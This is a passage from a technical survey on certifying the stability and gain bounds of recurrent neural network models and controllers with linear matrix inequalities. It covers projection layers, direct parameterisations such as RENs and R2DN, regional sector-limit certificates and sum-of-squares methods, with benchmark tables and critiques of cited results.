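A final layer moves the network's raw output z to a nearby point that satisfies the LMI. Projecting onto the LMI directly is hard, so the layer introduces a second matrix X and splits F(z) ≥ 0 into two constraints, F(z) = X and X ≥ 0. Projecting onto the first constraint requires a linear solve, and projecting onto the second requires an eigenvalue computation. COSMO and SCS use the same two operations. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm alternates between the two projections, with reflections and averaging in between, and converges to a point that satisfies both constraints.

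The convergence theorem concerns the limit, but in practice the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations. The point it returns satisfies F(z) = X exactly, but X may still have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Tang and colleagues counted how often this happened on systems with two states, and compared the results with those of the same network without the layer, trained with a penalty on violations. They tested both on systems like those in training, on slower systems and on systems with larger disturbances.

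| Method | Like training | Slower | Larger disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 12.0% | 94.4% | 77.7% |
| 500 iterations | 12.9% | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 iterations | 4.9% | 1.4% | 12.7% |
| 2,000 iterations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| 4,000 iterations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With 500 iterations, the layer did no better than the penalty on familiar systems. The layer did better on unfamiliar systems, where the penalty has little effect because it acted only on the training examples.

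A harder task required a feedback controller as well as an ellipsoid. On unfamiliar systems, the penalty-trained network violated the LMI in 79.2 percent of cases, and 56.7 percent of its controllers left the system unstable. With the layer, no controller left the system unstable after 1,000 or more iterations, but 3.4 percent of the outputs still violated the LMI after 4,000. The first-order solver SCS had no violations and took only 5.1 milliseconds per system, compared with 2.6 for the layer.

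The paper's claim that the layer enforces the LMI by construction is therefore too strong. A user could get a real guarantee by projecting onto F(z) ≥ εI with a small ε > 0, provided that this stricter set is not empty. Since the iterates converge to a point in this set, F(z) becomes positive definite after finitely many steps, which the user can check with a Cholesky factorisation.

Larger systems would be more difficult because the linear solve has n(n+1)/2 unknowns for n states. The solve also depends on A, so a direct method would have to factorise a new matrix for every system, which takes O(n⁶) operations.

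### Rewarding a stability margin

The training loss can also contain an SDP. In *dOPT*, Yang, Magoon and colleagues (2026) used this approach to learn switched linear systems, in which the state follows x(t+1) = Aᵢx(t) and the active matrix Aᵢ can change from step to step. Such a system can be unstable even if each matrix is stable. For example, alternating between the earlier pair [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [3, 0]] multiplies one coordinate by 9 every two steps. A single P that satisfies the Lyapunov inequality for every Aᵢ rules this out.

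At each training step, an SDP layer computes the largest margin m for which some P ≥ 0 with trace 1 satisfies

P − Aᵢ'PAᵢ ≥ mI for every i.

If the margin m is positive, the system is stable under any switching. The loss is the prediction error minus βm, where β > 0 is a fixed weight. This rewards stability but still allows a model with a negative margin.

In the one-state example, P = 1 and m = 1 − a², so training minimises (a − 1.01)² − β(1 − a²). The minimum is at a = 1.01/(1 + β). The trained model is stable with β = 0.02 (a = 0.990) but unstable with β = 0.005 (a = 1.005). A barrier would have kept the model stable at any weight, but the reward doesn't need a stable starting point, and a positive margin at the end of training still proves stability.

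The experiment used a simulated platoon of vehicles that lose radio contact partway through. Yang and colleagues used 16 short, noisy trajectories to learn one matrix for normal communication, another for lost communication, and the time of the switch between them. They also compared their method for differentiating through the SDP with existing software.

| Vehicles | States | Final margin m | Training, dOPT | Next fastest | CVXPYLayers |
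|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.0084 | 4.3 s | 8.0 s | 28.6 s |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0063 | 12.0 s | 21.4 s | 115 s |
| 10 | 30 | 0.0034 | 129 s | 242 s | 13,048 s |

Every method ended with a positive margin, so all the learned systems are certified. The margin falls with size mainly because P has trace 1, which makes its average eigenvalue 1/n. As a share of that average, the margin rises from 8 to 10 percent. Since every run used the reward, the comparison does not show whether training without it would have produced an unstable system.

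The speed advantage also matters less here than the table suggests. dOPT is designed to differentiate the full solution of an SDP, but this loss uses only the optimal value m. When the solution is unique, the gradient of m with respect to Aᵢ is −2PAᵢZᵢ, where Zᵢ is the dual matrix the solver returns for the i-th constraint. Computing this gradient takes two matrix products. Solving the SDP takes longer, at 0.47 seconds per step with 30 states, and accounted for about nine tenths of dOPT's training time.

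## Models that satisfy the inequality for every choice of parameters

A log-determinant barrier keeps a model certified only if every training step stays inside the feasible set, so each step needs a check. A direct parameterisation makes this check unnecessary. It is a formula that turns any list of numbers into the weights of a model that satisfies the LMI, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the numbers freely.

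### Reading the weights off a positive definite matrix

Revay and colleagues derived such a formula for recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), their models in Lur'e form. They start from the contraction LMI in its implicit form:

[[E + E' − M, −Ĉ₁', F'], [−Ĉ₁, 2Λ − D̂₁₁ − D̂₁₁', B̂₁'], [F, B̂₁, M]] > 0.

A solver would search for unknowns that make this matrix positive definite. Revay and colleagues choose the matrix first and work out the unknowns from it. Let X be any square matrix with 2n + q rows, let ε be a small positive number, and set

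H = X'X + εI.

Since v'Hv = |Xv|² + ε|v|², H is positive definite for every X. Now divide H into nine blocks, with n, q and n rows, and set it equal to the LMI matrix. (Their text gives the sizes as n, n and q, which does not fit the LMI.) Four of the unknowns are simply blocks of H:

F = H₃₁, B̂₁ = H₃₂, M = H₃₃, Ĉ₁ = −H₂₁.

The upper-left block determines only the symmetric part of E, so another free matrix Y supplies the rest:

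E = ½(H₁₁ + H₃₃ + Y − Y').

Suppose D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below the diagonal. Then Λ is half the diagonal of the middle block, H₂₂, and D̂₁₁ is the negative of the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal. Multiplying by E⁻¹ and Λ⁻¹ gives the weights, as in the implicit form. The input matrices, output matrices and biases do not appear in the contraction LMI, so they can take any values during training.

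With one state and one neuron, for example, take X = [[1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 1]] and ignore ε. Then

H = [[1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 1], [0, 1, 2]],

which gives F = 0, B̂₁ = 1, M = 2, Ĉ₁ = −1, Λ = 1 and E = 1.5. The model is x(t+1) = (2/3)σ(−x(t)), and it shrinks the distance between trajectories by at least a third at every step.

The formula can produce every model that has a contraction certificate of this kind. Multiplying all the unknowns in the LMI by the same positive number leaves the weights unchanged and scales the matrix by that number, so we can make the matrix exceed εI by choosing a large enough number. Subtracting εI then leaves a positive semidefinite matrix, which can be written as X'X.

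A linear model with one state, x(t+1) = ax(t), shows what happens when the data favour an unstable model. Here H has two rows, and

a = 2h₂₁/(h₁₁ + h₂₂).

Because H is positive definite, |h₂₁| is less than √(h₁₁h₂₂), which is at most the average of h₁₁ and h₂₂. So |a| < 1 for every X. Suppose the best fit to noisy data is a = 1.01. With X = [[s, s], [0, 0]] and ε = 0.01, a is s²/(s² + 0.01), which is 0.990 for s = 1 and 0.9999 for s = 10. Training therefore keeps enlarging X, and the model moves towards the edge of the stable set without reaching it.

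In exact arithmetic the model never reaches the boundary a = 1, but rounding can take it there. In single precision, which is common in training, s = 1,000 gives a = 1 exactly, because adding 0.01 to a million has no effect. A final Cholesky check of the LMI is therefore still worthwhile.

### Adding a gain bound

A bound g on the incremental gain requires two more terms. If the input has no direct path to the output in the linear part (D₂₂ = 0), a Schur complement reduces the dissipativity LMI to

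H > K'K + NN'/g², with K = [C₂, D₂₁, 0] and N = [[0], [−D̂₁₂], [B̂₂]].

Here H is again the matrix of the contraction LMI. The input and output matrices on the right are free, so we can choose them first, set

H = X'X + εI + K'K + NN'/g²,

and read off the remaining weights as before. If D₂₂ is not zero, it has to satisfy a condition of its own, which for a gain bound is |D₂₂| < g. Revay and colleagues give a formula for this matrix too, and for other supply rates with Q ≤ 0.

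Since every X gives a valid model, one can also draw X at random, fix the state equation, and fit only the output equation by least squares. These are called echo state networks, and they work only if the random dynamics are stable. The formula guarantees stability for a larger class of networks than earlier methods, which required a diagonal P.

### What the formula saves and what it does not

The largest models that Revay and colleagues trained had 75 states and 150 neurons. X then has 300 rows and 90,000 entries, out of about 118,000 parameters. Many of X's entries are redundant, because H is symmetric and has only 45,150 independent entries.

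The direct formula saves computation mainly by avoiding the need to solve an SDP. Searching over the same set with an interior-point solver would involve about 48,000 unknowns, and the Newton matrix alone would take up 18 GB. With the direct formula, each gradient step forms X'X once, which takes at most 27 million multiplications. Running the model over one training sequence of 1,024 samples takes about 40 million, so the guarantee adds little computation to training at this size.

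The matrices are still dense, so the number of parameters grows as the square of 2n + q, and the work to form X'X grows as the cube. There is also no simple way to use the formula to impose a pattern of zeros on D₁₁ other than the triangular one. A convolution, for instance, would need most connections to be absent and the rest to share weights.

The model also has to solve the neuron equation, w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b₂), at every time step. With a full D₁₁, this requires an iterative solver. With a triangular D₁₁, the model can compute the neurons one after another, but this is slow on a GPU, which is fast only when it can do many operations at once. A full D₁₁ does not seem to justify the iterative solver. On an aircraft-vibration benchmark, models with a full D₁₁ had errors between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points higher than triangular ones at every gain bound tested.

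The learned certificate can help to shrink a model after training. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, replaces the state x with Vz, where z is a shorter state and V is a tall matrix of full rank. The next value of x generally does not have the form Vz, so the method projects it onto that form with

(V'PV)⁻¹V'P.

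This is the orthogonal projection in the norm that P defines, so it cannot increase x'Px. The smaller model therefore satisfies the same LMI with V'PV in place of P, and it keeps the original model's contraction factor and gain bound. This holds for any V, although a poor V will make the model inaccurate. The number of neurons does not change, so the method gives little speedup when evaluating the neurons takes most of the computing time.

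### R2DN: a deep network without the implicit equation

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, avoid the neuron equation by setting D₁₁ = 0. On its own this would leave only a single layer of neurons. To restore depth, they replace the bank of scalar activation functions with a whole feedforward network φ:

w = φ(C₁x + D₁₂u + b₂).

The network φ has to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |Δw| ≤ |Δv|. Several direct parameterisations of such networks already exist, including convolutional ones. The linear part then only has to satisfy

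V(t+1) − V(t) < |Δw|² − |Δv|²

for two trajectories with the same input. The right side is never positive, so V falls. The weights again come from a free matrix:

H = X'X + εI + [[C₁'C₁, 0], [0, B̂₁B̂₁']].

This H has only 2n rows, whatever the size of φ. Its blocks give A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹B̂₁, with E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Y').

The argument is a small-gain test, which proved contraction of the earlier loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − kσ(x(t)) only for k < 0.5 instead of k < 1.5. Barbara and colleagues argue that the test loses less here because training chooses the linear part and the network together. The same loop supports them. Let ψ(x) = x − 2σ(x), whose slopes lie between −1 and 1, and rewrite the model as

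x(t+1) = (0.5 − k/2)x(t) + (k/2)ψ(x(t)).

The small-gain test now requires |0.5 − k/2| + k/2 < 1, which holds for every k from 0 up to 1.5. With φ = ψ, the test recovers the whole range.

For models with a gain bound, the new structure requires D₂₂ = 0. The input can still reach the output directly through φ, but Barbara and colleagues expect some loss of flexibility when the bound is tight. They leave passivity and other supply rates to future work. Their experiments cover only contracting models without a prescribed gain.

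The table gives the time that R2DNs and RENs take to compute one time step on an RTX 5090 GPU. The RENs have a triangular D₁₁ and a similar number of parameters to the R2DNs. In the observer task, the model estimates the state of a physical process from a measurement. In the image tasks, the model receives a picture one pixel at a time.

| Task | Neurons in REN | REN | R2DN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
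| F-16 vibration | 150 | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 |
| Observer | 200 | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 152 | 287 µs | 10.5 µs | 27 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78 | 153 µs | 10.5 µs | 15 |

In a fifth task, feedback control, the ratio was 46. The REN times come to between 1.9 and 2.0 microseconds per neuron in all four rows, so nearly all the time goes into computing the neurons in sequence. The ratios would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor, where computing neurons one at a time is less of a disadvantage.

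Training was also up to ten times faster. R2DN's final accuracy was similar to the REN's on most tasks, slightly worse on F-16 vibration and CIFAR-10, and better on the observer task. An R2DN also uses its parameters more efficiently as it grows. A network φ with k neurons in L layers has about k²/L weights, while a REN with k neurons has about k², so with ten layers the same number of weights gives about three times as many neurons.

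The linear part still has a dense X, with 4n² entries. Barbara and colleagues suggest a low-rank X plus a diagonal matrix, or many small linear systems in parallel. They have not tested either.

### State-space models with a prescribed gain

R2DN still has to process a sequence one step at a time. Structured state-space models, which have become popular for long sequences, avoid this by keeping the recurrence linear and putting the nonlinear functions between layers. Two consecutive linear steps can be combined into one, so a computer can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. With enough parallel hardware, 1,024 time steps take on the order of ten rounds of computation.

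Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, give such a model a prescribed gain. Each linear layer has a diagonal matrix A with the entries

λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i exp(θ)),

where μ and θ are free real numbers. The absolute value of λ is exp(−exp(μ)), which is below 1 for every μ; for μ = −3 it is 0.951. The direct term D is scaled to stay below the layer's gain bound. The formula then shrinks the free input and output matrices by a common factor until the gain LMI holds for a fixed choice of P. Fixing P makes the formula fast, but some linear systems that meet the gain bound are out of its reach.

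In each layer, a static function with Lipschitz bound ℓ follows a linear system, and a bypass adds the layer's input to its output. If the linear system has gain g₁, the layer has a gain of at most 1 + ℓg₁. The bound for the whole model is the product of the layers' bounds and the norms of the matrices at the model's two ends. The formula scales the last matrix so that this product equals the prescribed g. Zakwan and colleagues state the result for the ordinary gain, but the same calculation bounds the incremental gain, because the two gains are equal for a linear system and the Lipschitz bound on each static function applies to differences between signals.

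Multiplying the layers' worst-case gains can restrict the model more than necessary. With three layers and ℓg₁ = 1 in each, the layers contribute a factor of 8, so the last matrix has to shrink eightfold even if their true combined gain is much lower.

Zakwan and colleagues tested the model as a controller for four simulated wheeled robots, which had to reach their targets without hitting obstacles or each other. They computed a gain of 18.573 for the robots and limited the controller's gain to about 1/18.57, so that the product of the two gains would not exceed 1. The robots reached their targets without collisions.

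That result is not good evidence for the guarantee, because the robot model, as printed, has no finite gain. Each velocity command adds to the position, so a single pulse displaces the robot permanently, and the sum of its squared positions grows without limit. The figure 18.573 could be valid only for a modified model, such as one with a stabilising controller.

### An exact formula for firing-rate networks

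For the continuous-time firing-rate network dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + Bu), with slopes between 0 and 1, Gokhale and colleagues derived a formula in April 2026 that covers every W satisfying their contraction LMI. A Schur complement turns the LMI into

(P + W'Λ)Λ⁻¹(P + ΛW) ≤ 4(1 − c)P.

Both sides have the form of a matrix times its own transpose. In general, G'G ≤ K'K holds exactly when G = SK for some S with S'S ≤ I. Applying this and solving for W gives

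W = 2√(1 − c) Λ^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Λ⁻¹P.

To train the network, we write the three matrices on the right in terms of free parameters. The diagonal entries of Λ can be exponentials of free parameters, P^(1/2) can be V'V + εI, and S can be Z(I + Z'Z)^(−1/2), where V and Z are free matrices. The network then has slightly more than two parameters per weight.

For a single neuron, with r = √(P/Λ), the formula becomes W = 2√(1 − c) Sr − r², where S is between −1 and 1. Completing the square shows that W is at most 1 − c and can take any value below that. Setting c = 1 and r² = 5 gives W = −5, as in the earlier example of a neuron with strong but helpful feedback.

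The formula produces exactly the models that satisfy the LMI, so it misses some contracting models, such as the two-neuron network with off-diagonal weights 2.4 and −2.4, which has no quadratic certificate.

Gokhale and colleagues used the formula for image classification. Their classifier uses the network's equilibrium, x = σ(Wx + b), as a layer of a larger model, and contraction guarantees that this equilibrium exists and is unique. They compared the classifier with monDEQ, an equilibrium network from 2020.

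| Data | monDEQ: parameters | Accuracy | Contracting network: parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84,000 | 99.1% | 89,000 | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 172,000 | 74.0% | 134,000 | 78.27% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented training data | 854,000 | 82.0% | 134,000 | 82.30% |

The larger set of certified weights may not explain all of the improvement, because the two models also differ in how they obtain W. In the contracting network, other learned networks compute W and b for each image, whereas monDEQ uses the same W for all images.

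The size of the certified set is also unlikely, in principle, to explain the gain. A unique equilibrium requires only the simpler test ΛW + W'Λ < 2Λ, and every W that satisfies the contraction LMI also passes this test. Imposing contraction therefore shrinks the set of weights an equilibrium layer can use. The weights' dependence on the image probably accounts for most of the gain, though only a comparison with fixed weights could settle this.

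### Dissipative networks with a fixed layout

The X'X construction produces a dense H, but a layered network needs certain blocks of H to be zero. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (September 2026) sets those blocks to zero, then adds a multiple of the identity large enough to compensate for this change. It uses the same multiplier λ for every neuron and sets λ above the largest eigenvalue of the terms that λ has to outweigh.

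Both steps reduce the set of models that training can reach. The single multiplier has an effect that is easy to quantify. For slopes between 0 and 1, the neuron part of the LMI contains the block

λ[[2I, −W₂'], [−W₂, 2I]],

where W₂ connects one hidden layer to the next. The block is positive definite only if the largest singular value of W₂ is below 2. With separate multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for the two layers, the limit would be 2√(λ₁/λ₂), which can be as large as one likes.

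Luong and Moon (2026), in *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems*, apply the same construction to a recurrent network with several layers of state. Their certificate compares a trajectory with zero, not with another trajectory, and it ties the biases to σ(0). With tanh, the biases are zero and the model is an odd function, so reversing the signs of the input and the starting state reverses the sign of the output. Such a model would not fit a machine that responds differently to pushing and pulling.

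### Whether built-in stability costs accuracy

An unconstrained model has a larger set of possible weights, so its best fit to the training data is at least as good as a constrained model's. The experiments show how much this affects performance on new data.

In 2021, Revay and colleagues trained RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 with a shaker mounted on its wing. They used four recordings of 73,728 samples for training and three for testing. To measure a model's sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs that gave the largest difference in outputs relative to the difference in inputs. This gives a lower bound on the incremental gain, which the LMI bounds from above. The table gives their results for a triangular D₁₁.

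| Guaranteed gain bound g | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Requiring contraction alone did not visibly reduce accuracy. With no gain bound or a loose one, the REN had a slightly lower test error than an LSTM of the same size and was far less sensitive to disturbances. When Revay and colleagues applied a small adversarial disturbance, the LSTM and a plain recurrent network had gains of 290 or more, while two RENs with gain bounds had gains of 37 and 8.6.

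However, tightening the gain bound g to 10 nearly doubled the error. Some of this increase is unavoidable if the aircraft itself amplifies certain vibrations more than tenfold, since no model with a gain below 10 could then reproduce them. For g up to 40, the guaranteed bound was close to the measured gain, so the certificate was only slightly conservative in that range.

Accuracy also depends on how expressive the certified class is. The group's 2020 networks, which have D₁₁ = 0, are contracting too, but their error was 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the REN.

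On the Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark, an electronic circuit with a nonlinear element between two linear filters, the REN again had the best combination of accuracy and robustness. Its sensitivity was about 1 percent of the plain recurrent network's. The models had about 42,000 parameters and trained on two noisy recordings of 8,192 samples.

These results are now five years old, and LSTMs are no longer a strong baseline. Both benchmarks also involve stable systems, where a stability constraint should do the least harm.

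*Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* gives a clearer test with the 2026 feedforward models because it compares the same kind of network with and without the constraint. The data come from simulations of a mass on a damped spring and two- and three-joint robot arms. The table lists mean prediction errors in units of 0.01.

| System | Training noise | 100 samples: plain | Dissipative | 200 samples: plain | Dissipative |
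|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on spring | Yes | 38.9 | 14.3 | 5.02 | 4.42 |
| Mass on spring | No | 11.1 | 8.21 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Two joints | Yes | 32.8 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| Two joints | No | 23.2 | 14.7 | 6.96 | 11.0 |
| Three joints | Yes | 20.0 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.95 |
| Three joints | No | 10.3 | 5.84 | 2.44 | 5.79 |

The dissipative network was better than the plain network in all six cases with 100 samples, but worse in five of them with 200. For the arm with three joints and no noise, doubling the data cut the plain network's error by three quarters but barely changed the dissipative network's. This is the usual pattern for a model that is too restricted. The constraint makes up for missing data when samples are few, but prevents the model from fitting the data when there are more.

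The restriction may come from using a single multiplier or from imposing passivity. The simulated machines are passive in continuous time, but sampling can destroy passivity, as an earlier example showed. The constraint may therefore impose a property that the sampled system doesn't have.

The constraint increased training time by 22 to 74 percent. A dissipative neural differential equation from 2025 took 34 to 50 times as long to train as the dissipative network and had higher errors on all three systems.

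Luong and Moon's recurrent version shows no such crossover. Its error was at most a fifth of an unconstrained recurrent network's on the mass and spring, and 48 to 78 percent of that network's on a two-joint robot arm, with 200 samples and with 400. They also compared it with a physics-informed network, whose training loss penalises violations of the known equations of motion. With 200 samples from the arm, the physics-informed network's error was only 39 percent (noisy data) and 27 percent (clean data) of the dissipative network's, although Luong and Moon describe the dissipative network as better throughout. With 400 samples, the dissipative network was slightly more accurate. A physics-informed network is therefore probably the better choice when the equations are known and data are scarce, though the resulting model is not certified.

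The evidence does not suggest that enforcing stability generally reduces accuracy. The larger accuracy losses occurred when the gain bound was tight or the construction covered only part of the certified set.

### Systems that no contracting model can imitate

Some losses do not depend on the quality of the construction. With a constant input, a contracting model has exactly one equilibrium. The system

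x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

has three, at 0 and at about ±0.96. Trajectories that start above zero settle at 0.96, and those that start below zero settle at −0.96. A contracting model sends both to the same point. If half the trajectories end at each value, the root-mean-square error of its long-run prediction is at least 0.96, however many neurons it has.

The same argument excludes a model that oscillates without a periodic input, or one that has to store information indefinitely. Suppose a model has to output whether the number of pulses it has received is odd or even. Two input histories that differ by one pulse lead to different states, but once the pulses stop, contraction makes the states converge, and the outputs converge with them. An ordinary recurrent network can solve this task with two stable equilibria.

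Models that satisfy the contraction LMI can have long but finite memory. In the digit task that Barbara and colleagues used, the model reads 784 pixels before answering. A difference caused by the first pixel can retain a tenth of its size in the norm that P defines only if α is at least 0.997, which the LMI permits.

A contracting model can sometimes track a system with several equilibria if it also receives a measurement from that system. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to estimate the state of a simulated reaction–diffusion process, a simple model of combustion along a line, from one sensor in the middle. The REN had 51 states and 200 neurons and learned from 100,000 time steps. Two simulations of the process from different starting states did not converge to each other, so running a copy of the process would not have revealed its state. The REN's estimate started from the wrong state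 and quickly approached the true one. (The printed equation would contract by itself, because diffusion over a line of length 1 outweighs the reaction. The simulation presumably used weaker diffusion or a longer line.)

This works because the true state only has to be one of the trajectories of the estimator. If the estimator predicts the next state correctly whenever its own state is correct, the true trajectory is among its solutions, and contraction draws all its other solutions towards that one. If the prediction is off by at most ρ, the estimation error eventually falls below

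(2ρ/(1 − α))√κ,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. The bound ρ has to hold for every state that the process can reach, though, and training measures it only at sampled states.

If no measurement is available, the model needs more freedom. Revay and colleagues point out that the LMI also allows a factor α above 1. For the tanh system, α = 2 is enough because its slope never exceeds 2. The certificate then proves only that the distance between trajectories at most doubles at each step, which does not establish stability. A user who needs both several equilibria and a stability guarantee has to use a certificate that holds only near one of them.

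## Neural networks in feedback loops: certificates for a region

The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to it. A regional certificate proves only that a particular set of states lies inside this region, so it can handle systems with several equilibria, such as x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)). It also suits many loops in which a neural network controls a plant (the system being controlled).

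### Why a global certificate may not exist

Actuators have limits, and an unstable plant can move beyond what they can correct. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give an example in which one state follows

x₂(t+1) = 1.05x₂(t) + 0.1u(t), with u between −1 and 1.

If x₂ is 2 or more, its next value is at least 2.1 − 0.1 = 2. No controller can then bring x₂ back to zero, so no controller has a global certificate.

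The slope limits can also rule out a global certificate. In *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) studied loops with an integrator, which sums the tracking error so that the controller removes any lasting offset. The global LMI must cover the case in which every neuron has slope 0. In that case, the network model doesn't respond to its inputs and the integrator keeps its value forever, so the LMI has no solution.

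### Tighter limits over a region

A one-state loop shows how a regional certificate works. Take an unstable plant that multiplies its state by 1.2 at every step, with a single tanh neuron as the controller:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − tanh(x(t)).

With slopes between 0 and 1, the global LMI fails because slope 0 gives x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), which is unstable. But if |x| ≤ 2, the line from the origin to any point (x, tanh(x)) on the curve has a slope between tanh(2)/2 = 0.48 and 1. The loop therefore multiplies the state by a factor between 0.2 and 0.72, and x² falls at every step.

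These limits, which engineers call sector limits, apply only to chords with one end at the equilibrium. They are enough for a stability test, which compares a trajectory only with the equilibrium. They are also tighter than limits on all chords, whose slopes can be as low as 0.07 on the same interval.

The limits weaken as the interval grows. For |x| ≤ r, the largest factor is 1.2 − tanh(r)/r, which stays below 1 up to r ≈ 5.00. Trajectories diverge beyond that point, so in this example the method can certify almost the entire region of attraction.

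Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended this idea to deep networks in a loop with a linear plant. The user first chooses a bound rᵢ on how far the input of each first-layer neuron may move from its equilibrium value. Interval arithmetic then gives bounds for the later layers. Each neuron gets its own sector limits, which form two diagonal matrices a and b. With all signals measured from the equilibrium, the Lyapunov condition becomes

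V(t) − V(t+1) − 2(Δw − aΔv)'Λ(bΔv − Δw) > 0.

This is again an LMI in P and Λ. It also works for networks with biases, because the chords start at the equilibrium, wherever that lies.

How much a region helps depends on the activation function. For tanh with its equilibrium at zero, a small region gives slope limits close to 1. For a ReLU neuron whose equilibrium input is zero, a region doesn't tighten the limits, because chords from the equilibrium have slopes 0 and 1 on every interval around zero. If the equilibrium input is 1 and the input stays within 2 of it, the limits tighten to 0.5 and 1.

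### Why the ellipsoid must fit

The sector limits hold only while the neurons' inputs stay within their bounds, and a decrease in V does not guarantee that they will. The earlier two-state example, with A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] and P = diag(1, 4), shows this if the sector limits hold only for |x₁| ≤ 1. Starting from (0.9, 1.5), the next state is (1.95, 0.75). V falls from 9.8 to 6.1, but x₁ is outside its bound, so the proof does not cover the next step.

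The remedy is to certify only an ellipsoid x'Px ≤ 1 that lies entirely within the bounds. For example, any state in the ellipsoid x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 1 has |x₁| ≤ 1, so V decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. The same argument then applies to every later state.

If the input of first-layer neuron i moves by cᵢx, where cᵢ is a row of C₁, its largest movement over the ellipsoid is the square root of cᵢP⁻¹cᵢ'. By a Schur complement, this is at most rᵢ exactly when

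[[rᵢ², cᵢ], [cᵢ', P]] ≥ 0.

This adds one LMI in P for each neuron in the first layer. Minimising the trace of P then makes the ellipsoid large. The bounds rᵢ must stay fixed during each solve because the sector limits depend on them. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest solving the SDP for several values of rᵢ and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

Checking the fit matters even more if V is not quadratic. Detailleur and colleagues give the example

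x(t+1) = 2x(t), V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5.

For |x| ≤ 1/2, V is positive and falls by at least x² at every step, although the system is unstable. This happens because V has a peak at zero and decreases as trajectories move away from it. Every set of the form V ≤ γ with γ ≥ 0 contains the points 2 and −2, so none fits inside |x| ≤ 1/2, and the check detects the error.

### A pendulum and a car

In 2020, Yin and colleagues tested their method on two simulated plants. Both controllers were neural networks with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained with reinforcement learning.

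In the first test, the controller balanced an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, using a motor with a torque of at most 0.7 Nm. Gravity exerts up to 0.74 Nm on this pendulum, so the motor cannot hold it still at more than about 72 degrees from upright. The certificate assumed an angle θ of at most 0.73 radians (42 degrees) and inputs of at most 0.1 to the first-layer neurons. Both assumptions held throughout the resulting ellipsoid.

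The second test was to keep a car in its lane at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The model had four states: the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The steering angle was limited to 30 degrees, and the certificate had to allow for actuator dynamics missing from the model. Yin and colleagues compared a certificate that used only the sector limits with one that also used an "off-by-one" constraint, which links each neuron's input and output at one step to those at the next.

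The extra constraint raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the region grew by a factor of about 1.9. The paper describes the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would give a factor of 3.4. The constraint also allowed the bound on the first-layer inputs to rise from 0.67 to 1.4 before the SDP became infeasible. However, each neuron adds a state to the certificate, so P gains 64 rows.

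### Regions for recurrent network models

La Bella and colleagues put the neurons in the plant model instead of the controller. The controller is a linear feedback of the model's state. They developed two ways to obtain a region.

One method narrows the sector limits, as in the one-state example. It finds a certificate whenever the loop's linearisation at the equilibrium is stable, but choosing good limits takes a series of SDPs. The other method compares tanh with a saturation, which is linear between −1 and 1. The difference between them is at most 0.24 times the input, and a single SDP finds both the ellipsoid and the region in which the saturation inequality holds. This LMI is larger because every neuron appears in it twice.

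They tested both methods on a simulated process that neutralises acidity, using a recurrent network fitted to 30,000 samples. The controller included an integrator, and the global LMI had no solution. With three network states, both regional methods worked, and the saturation method certified a larger ellipsoid. With more than three, the saturation method ran into numerical problems, but the method with narrowed limits worked for every size tested, up to 50 states. Requiring stronger noise rejection shrank the certified region under both methods.

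### Sum-of-squares polynomials

Quadratic functions give ellipsoids, which may fit a region of attraction poorly. Higher-degree polynomials can describe other shapes, and an SDP can still find them. A polynomial is non-negative if it is a sum of squares, that is, if it equals z'Wz for a vector z of monomials and some matrix W ≥ 0. Requiring both V and its decrease to have this form gives an LMI in the coefficients.

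The strongest argument for this approach is that it can describe a ReLU network exactly. The conditions

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w(w − v) = 0

hold only for w = ReLU(v). Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, used them to certify networks in a loop with a polynomial plant, and let V depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. This can help even at degree two. The earlier network x(t+1) = ReLU(−5x(t)) is stable but has no certificate from the slope restriction. Let w = ReLU(−5x) and V = x² + w². The next state is w, and the next neuron output is ReLU(−5w) = 0 because w is never negative. V therefore falls by exactly x² at every step, which proves stability.

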